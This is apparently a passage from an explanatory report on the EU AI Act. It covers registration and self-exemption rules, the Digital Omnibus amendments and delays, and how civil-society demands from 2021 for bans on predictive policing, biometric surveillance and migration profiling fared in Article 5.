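Public authorities must register their use of Annex III systems, and their entries include a summary of the impact assessment. This gives EDRi much of what it wanted on public registration, but not for policing, migration and border control, the areas that worried it most. Authorities in those areas register in a section closed to the public. Under *Article 49*, their entries contain only the first three items on the deployer's list, which don't include the summary.

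Deployers also have to tell people when they use an Annex III system to make or help make decisions about them. Under Article 86, anyone seriously affected by such a decision can ask the deployer for a clear explanation of the system's role and the main elements of the decision. Article 85 lets anyone complain to the national authority about a breach of the Act. These rights would help a claimant wrongly accused of fraud find out what happened. They would do less to put it right, because the authority only has to take the complaint into account, and the claimant would need another law to get the decision reversed or get compensation. The Act extended the EU's rules on collective actions to AI, but those rules protect consumers against traders, so they are little use in a dispute with a welfare office.

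Lawmakers also added a new kind of self-assessment. Article 6(3) lets a provider decide that its system is not high-risk, even though it falls in an Annex III area, if the system poses no significant risk of harm. This may apply to a system that does a narrow procedural task, improves work a person has already finished, detects patterns in past decisions without replacing human review, or does preparatory work.

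This exemption makes sense, since software that only checks whether a benefit form is complete hardly needs to meet every requirement for high-risk systems. The fraud tool could not use it, because a system that profiles people always counts as high-risk. Authorities can overrule a provider's classification, and fine a provider that misclassified its system to avoid the rules. But they have to find the system first, so it was important that Article 49(2) required providers to register the systems they had exempted.

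### The Digital Omnibus

In November 2025 the Commission proposed deleting Article 49(2), which would have let a provider exempt its own system without leaving a public record. EDRi's *AI Omnibus* reported that 60 signatories, including EDRi, sent lawmakers a joint letter calling Article 49(2) one of the Act's most important transparency safeguards.

The Parliament and the Council both restored registration in their versions, but required less information. According to EDRi's *Open Letter Safeguard AI Act* (15 April 2026), both versions left out the countries where the provider sells the system and the provider's reason for claiming the exemption. Without the reason, an outsider can see that a company has exempted itself but has little basis for disputing it. The final deal in May kept the registration duty, according to AI Law Wiki's *EU AI Act Implementation Milestones 2026* (2026). The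 shorter entries probably survived too, since both institutions had agreed on them.

EDRi and 40 other signatories of the April letter asked the EU to reject the Omnibus altogether. They complained that the Commission had gone far beyond "technical changes" without an impact assessment or adequate public consultation. They also objected that all three institutions wanted to limit the power of equality and human rights bodies to demand documents directly from companies and authorities. For someone in the welfare claimant's position, this could matter more than the register, because these bodies can ask questions an individual would not know to ask.

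The letter also opposed the Parliament's plan to loosen the rules for AI in regulated products, especially medical devices. The final text was more cautious. A new Article 2(13) lets the Commission limit some of the Act's requirements where product law already gives equal or better protection, provided that the overall level of protection does not fall (Osborne Clarke, *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI*, 2026). The effect will depend on detailed rules the Commission must adopt by 2 August 2027.

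The Omnibus's largest change was the delay, which Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) lists first among its effects. The duties for Annex III systems, originally due in August 2026, now start on 2 December 2027, and those for AI in regulated products start on 2 August 2028. A main reason was that the harmonised standards, a form of private rulemaking that EDRi had distrusted, were late. Industry groups were also dissatisfied and, according to AI Law Wiki, called the deal a missed opportunity for deeper simplification.

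After the deal, EDRi's *AI Omnibus deal* urged the Parliament to vote it down. The Parliament did not, and the Council approved the deal on 29 June 2026 (Digital Policy Alert, *Council of the European Union adopted Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation*, 2026). The public register is also late. Henning's *Civil society warns EU AI Act delays weaken critical safeguards* (2026) reported that the Commission would not set it up until the second half of 2027. Until December 2027, the company selling the fraud tool does not have to carry out even the self-assessment that EDRi considered too weak.

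## Which red lines did civil society demand in 2021, and which became law?

EDRi and its allies wanted the law to ban much more than live facial recognition. They set out their demands in an open letter of 12 January 2021, three months before the proposal, and in a joint statement of 30 November that responded to it. Most of the practices they named now appear in Article 5 of the AI Act, but the law usually bans only part of what they wanted, and it restricts police and border authorities the least.

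### A letter in January, a statement in November

EDRi led both texts and many of the same organisations signed them, so they are easy to confuse. EDRi's *Civil society calls for AI red lines* (2021) lists 61 other organisations that signed the January letter with EDRi, plus three that signed later. The signatories asked for "red lines" in five areas: biometric mass surveillance, border and migration control, social scoring and access to benefits, predictive policing, and risk assessment in criminal justice.

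EDRi and the other signatories wanted the law to prohibit biometric mass surveillance and predictive policing. They asked for "a ban or moratorium" on AI at the border until independent assessors had checked the technology against human rights standards. For welfare and criminal justice, they asked for legal limits rather than a ban.

Shortly before the proposal was published, EDRi and 14 other groups wrote to the Commission again about a leaked draft. They welcomed its bans but complained that public authorities could avoid them by citing "public security". The published proposal had no such general exception, though it did have the narrower exceptions for live facial recognition. It still lacked the bans they wanted on predictive policing and on AI in migration control.

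The November statement, which EDRi drafted with nine other organisations, had nine goals, the second of which was wider bans. Others included duties for deployers, redress, accessibility for disabled people, and public information about the energy AI uses. By then the demand on migration had narrowed from a moratorium on all automated technology to a ban on profiling that restricts the right to asylum or makes procedures unfair. The statement also included no separate ban on AI in welfare and relied mainly on duties for deployers there.

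Counts of the signatories range from 114 to about 120, probably because some signed late. Computer Weekly's *Over 100 civil society groups call for changes to EU AI Act* gives 114, and the list on EDRi's website has since grown to 124. A count of 115 probably comes from adding EDRi to the 114, although EDRi is itself a signatory.

### Why ban a use instead of regulating it?

The signatories argued that safeguards cannot make some uses of AI acceptable. In January, they wrote that predictive policing treats people as suspects because of inferences about a wider group, which undermines the presumption of innocence. Better accuracy would not remove that objection. They added that seemingly neutral data such as postcodes can stand in for race.

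Border authorities had tested AI meant to detect lies, which the signatories said had no credible scientific basis. That is a good reason not to use it, but a law requiring accuracy should also stop its use without a ban. The case for a ban is stronger if the company selling the system checks its accuracy itself, as the proposal allowed.

The signatories also did not trust governments and companies with the discretion that exceptions in data protection law gave them. A ban leaves less to interpret, and the signatories said clear limits would also give companies certainty.

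The case for regulating by risk is that a ban removes good uses along with bad ones. For example, police can use software to estimate whether a violent partner will attack again, and protect the victim accordingly. The ban proposed in the November statement covered police risk assessments "for the purpose of predicting crimes", which seems to include this software. Such software can also fail people, and the European Commission's *Report adopted pursuant to Article 112(1) of Regulation (EU) 2024/1689* (2026) mentions it among reported AI incidents. But testing and human oversight might fix a bad tool of this kind without banning good ones.

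Governments wanted to give police more freedom to use AI than the Commission had proposed. On 29 November 2021, the day before the statement, the presidency of the Council of the European Union circulated a draft that slightly extended the permitted purposes of live facial recognition and removed police "crime analytics" from the high-risk list.

Much of the disagreement was about the burden of proof. Under the January moratorium, border authorities would have had to wait for independent evidence that a system respected human rights before using it. Under the risk-based approach, they may use the system if they and the provider follow the rules, and critics have to show that the rules are not enough.

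### What happened to each demand

The right-hand column follows the text of the AI Act as amended in July 2026, which Osborne Clarke reproduces.

| Demand in November 2021 | The 2021 proposal | The AI Act |
|---|---|---|
| Manipulation: ban it without a harm threshold | Banned subliminal techniques likely to cause physical or psychological harm | Also bans deceptive techniques; harm can be of any kind but must be "significant" |
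| Exploited vulnerabilities: cover all protected characteristics, without a harm threshold | Covered age and physical or mental disability, with the same harm threshold | Adds "a specific social or economic situation"; harm must be significant |
| Social scoring: include private companies | Banned it for public authorities only | Bans it for companies too |
| Emotion recognition: ban it | No ban; a duty to tell people; high-risk for police and border authorities | Bans it at work and in education, except for medical or safety reasons; high-risk elsewhere |
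| Biometric categorisation: ban it in public spaces, and everywhere for sensitive traits | No ban; a duty to tell people, except in detecting crime | Bans inferring race, political opinions, union membership, beliefs, sex life or sexual orientation; exception for law enforcement |
| Predictive policing: ban it | No ban; high-risk | Bans predicting that a person will offend "based solely" on profiling or personality traits |
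| Migration control: ban profiling that restricts asylum or makes procedures unfair | No ban; high-risk | No specific ban; high-risk |

The Act bans predictive policing only when the prediction is based "solely" on profiling or personality traits. The ban applies, for example, if a police force uses software to score residents on how likely they are to commit burglary, based only on their age, address, debts and friends. It does not apply if the software helps a detective assess someone whose fingerprints were found in a burgled house, because the Act exempts software that supports a human assessment already based on objective facts linked to a crime.

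The Act does not settle whether a score still depends solely on profiling when a police force adds an old arrest to the profile. The force might argue that it does not. A court could reply that the arrest is just more personal data in the profile, since the Act uses the GDPR's broad definition of profiling.

The ban also covers only predictions about individuals, although in January the signatories had objected to forecasts of "where, and by whom" crimes would be committed. Software that sends patrols to certain streets remains legal because it doesn't score individuals, even if residents get stopped more often as a result.

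The Act's ban on manipulation covers more kinds of harm than the 2021 proposal did, but the harm must be more serious. ALLAI's *AIA in-depth #2* had found that the 2021 ban reached only "a very rare and narrow set of practices". The Act adds financial harm and applies to systems that distort someone's behaviour even if nobody intended it. A chatbot that talks a pensioner out of his savings could therefore break the law even if he suffers no psychological injury. But a chatbot that manipulates users into paying an extra €5 a month might not, unless a court adds their losses together. The signatories had wanted no harm threshold because they considered the loss of autonomy a harm in itself.

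Whether emotion recognition is legal depends on where it is used. An employer may not use cameras to read the moods of call centre staff, but a border guard may use similar software on an asylum seeker if it meets the high-risk requirements.

The ban on biometric categorisation instead covers only certain traits. It partly meets the demand for a ban on "AI physiognomy", since it forbids guessing someone's politics or religion from their face, but it does not mention personality, gender identity or disability. Its exception for "categorizing of biometric data in the area of law enforcement" is loosely worded, and police could read it as permission to sort faces by race.

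The signatories did better on social scoring. As they had asked, lawmakers extended the ban to companies and dropped the word "trustworthiness". But lawmakers kept the condition that the scoring takes place "over a certain period of time", which the signatories had wanted to remove. The ban also applies only if the score leads to treatment that is unjustified, disproportionate or unrelated to the context the data came from, so an ordinary credit score is not banned.

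### National security and migration databases

None of these bans applies to AI systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, even if a private company runs them, because Article 2(3) excludes such systems from the whole Act. The 2021 proposal expressly excluded only military systems. The Council's November draft added national security, on the ground that the EU treaties leave it to each country.

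The word "exclusively" limits the national security exemption, so a camera network that police also use to find burglars stays within the Act. But a government could say that a system serves only national security, and outsiders would find that hard to check. Campaigners feared governments would use the exemption to introduce biometric mass surveillance without any of the Act's safeguards. They wanted governments to justify each exception individually.

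The signatories also wanted to end the proposal's exemption for the EU's large databases, such as Eurodac, which holds asylum seekers' fingerprints. The Act instead gives AI components of these databases that are in use before 2 August 2027 until the end of 2030 to comply, although the bans already apply to them.

### How the EU can add a ban now

In the November statement, the signatories also asked for a way to add bans as technology changed. Under the proposal, the Commission could add uses to the high-risk list through a delegated act, which takes effect unless the Parliament or the Council objects, but it could not add to the bans in Article 5. The signatories wanted the same procedure for bans, along with written criteria for what makes a use unacceptable.

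Letting the Commission add bans itself would have been faster than passing a new law, but the Commission could then have outlawed a product without a vote by lawmakers. It might also have put existing bans at risk. The final Act lets the Commission remove uses from the high-risk list as well as add them, and a power to add bans could likewise have been extended to removing them.

Lawmakers did not grant the power, so Article 5 can change only through legislation, but the Commission must review the list of bans every year under the European Commission's *Article 112*. Bertuzzi (2026) reported in *AI Act's bans, high-risk use cases first review expected in April* that the first review had missed its August 2025 deadline. The Commission published the review on 20 May 2026 and set its own criteria for new bans. A practice must undermine EU values or fundamental rights, not already be covered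 by Article 5, and fall into a gap left by other EU laws.

The European Commission found little support for new bans. Most of the governments at its consultation meeting saw no need for any, and just over 10% of the 547 respondents to a wider consultation proposed some. However, the Commission counted everyone who skipped the question as satisfied with the list of bans, so the 10% figure is weak evidence of what respondents thought.

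The Commission also decided that AI in migration management did not meet the threshold for a ban. On emotion recognition in migration, it cited a lack of evidence that the high-risk rules were insufficient. Those rules had not begun to apply, so nobody could have had such evidence. The Commission looked at 3,791 reported incidents from a database that relied mostly on media coverage, but journalists may never learn what software a border agency uses.

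The review did find a gap around "nudification" apps, which generate sexual images of real people without their consent. The bans on manipulation did not fit, because the app does not manipulate the person in the picture. Lawmakers had already agreed on a ban on 7 May 2026, 13 days before the review appeared, according to Digital Policy Alert's *European Parliament and Council of the EU reached provisional agreement*. The ban is in the Digital Omnibus, which Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026) describes as the first formal set of amendments to the Act.

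The ban on nudification apps took effect on 2 December 2026 and also covers AI-generated child sexual abuse material, as the European Commission's *AI Act ban on nudification apps starts applying* (2026) explains. Providers may not sell a system that is designed to make such images, or one that can easily make them and lacks adequate safeguards, so a general image generator with adequate safeguards remains legal. Someone who makes an image at home for private reasons is not a deployer under the Act, so only other laws can apply to them.

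Neither the January letter nor the November statement had mentioned such apps. The new ban weakens the argument that legislation is too slow, since it began to apply less than nine months after Bertuzzi reported that lawmakers and governments were pushing for it. But an amending law was already under negotiation, and governments supported the ban. A ban on profiling asylum seekers would have neither advantage today.

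### What the campaigners thought of the result

The coalition assessed the Act on 3 April 2024 in a joint analysis, published by Amnesty International as *EU's AI Act fails to set gold standard for human rights* (2024). It called the partial bans "an important signal" but feared that their loopholes would make the remaining uses look legitimate. It also objected that European companies could still export systems that the EU had banned. The gains it listed included accessibility requirements for high-risk systems and a duty on providers of large general-purpose models to document energy consumption.

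Its harshest criticism was that none of the bans "meaningfully apply" in migration. This is mostly fair, but the analysis is wrong that the Act bans biometric categorisation only at work and in education. That limit applies to the ban on emotion recognition. The categorisation ban covers every setting, with an exception for law enforcement but not for migration authorities as such.

In December 2024, Fernandez wrote that EDRi had led "a coalition of over 150 civil society organisations" calling for an AI Act that respected human rights. Neither of the 2021 texts had that many signatories. She did not say there how she had counted the organisations, nor did she assess the law itself.

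She did so later, in an undated profile of EDRi by the MacArthur Foundation, an American funder that has given the network $1.02 million since 2022. Fernandez said the coalition had wanted limits on the most harmful uses of AI, especially in policing, migration control and the public sector. She said it had been "partially successful", with "a huge exception: law enforcement and migration control". That exception covers two of the three areas she had named, so her claim is more modest than "partially successful" alone suggests.

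### How much credit does the campaign deserve?

The Council's draft from the day before the November statement already extended the social scoring ban to companies and protected people who were vulnerable because of their social or economic situation. The statement therefore cannot have caused these two changes, though earlier lobbying may have contributed to them.

The campaign also had powerful allies in the EU's data protection authorities, whose joint opinion called for bans on biometric identification in public and on some uses of AI that could lead to discrimination. EDRi's *2021* (2021), a review of the year by its head of policy, Diego Naranjo, said EDRi's work had contributed to that opinion. That is possible, but the authorities had their own expertise and reasons to want strict rules.

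The campaign and the European Parliament probably influenced each other. The January letter quoted the Parliament's warning that predictive policing could lead to "grave misuse", so the Parliament had raised the problem before the coalition made its demand. Later that year, according to Naranjo, a coalition of 42 organisations led by EDRi changed some political groups' positions on a Parliament report about AI in criminal law. He also reported that 280 members had backed an amendment calling for a ban on biometric mass surveillance, a substantial number but well short of a majority.

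By June 2023 the Parliament's negotiating position would have banned predictive policing, as well as emotion recognition by police and border guards, at work and in schools. EU governments accepted the emotion recognition ban for workplaces and schools but not for police and border guards, and the final law narrowed the ban on predictive policing. The campaign can reasonably claim to have helped build support in the Parliament for bans the Commission had left out. It had much less influence over the governments, which run the police and border forces.
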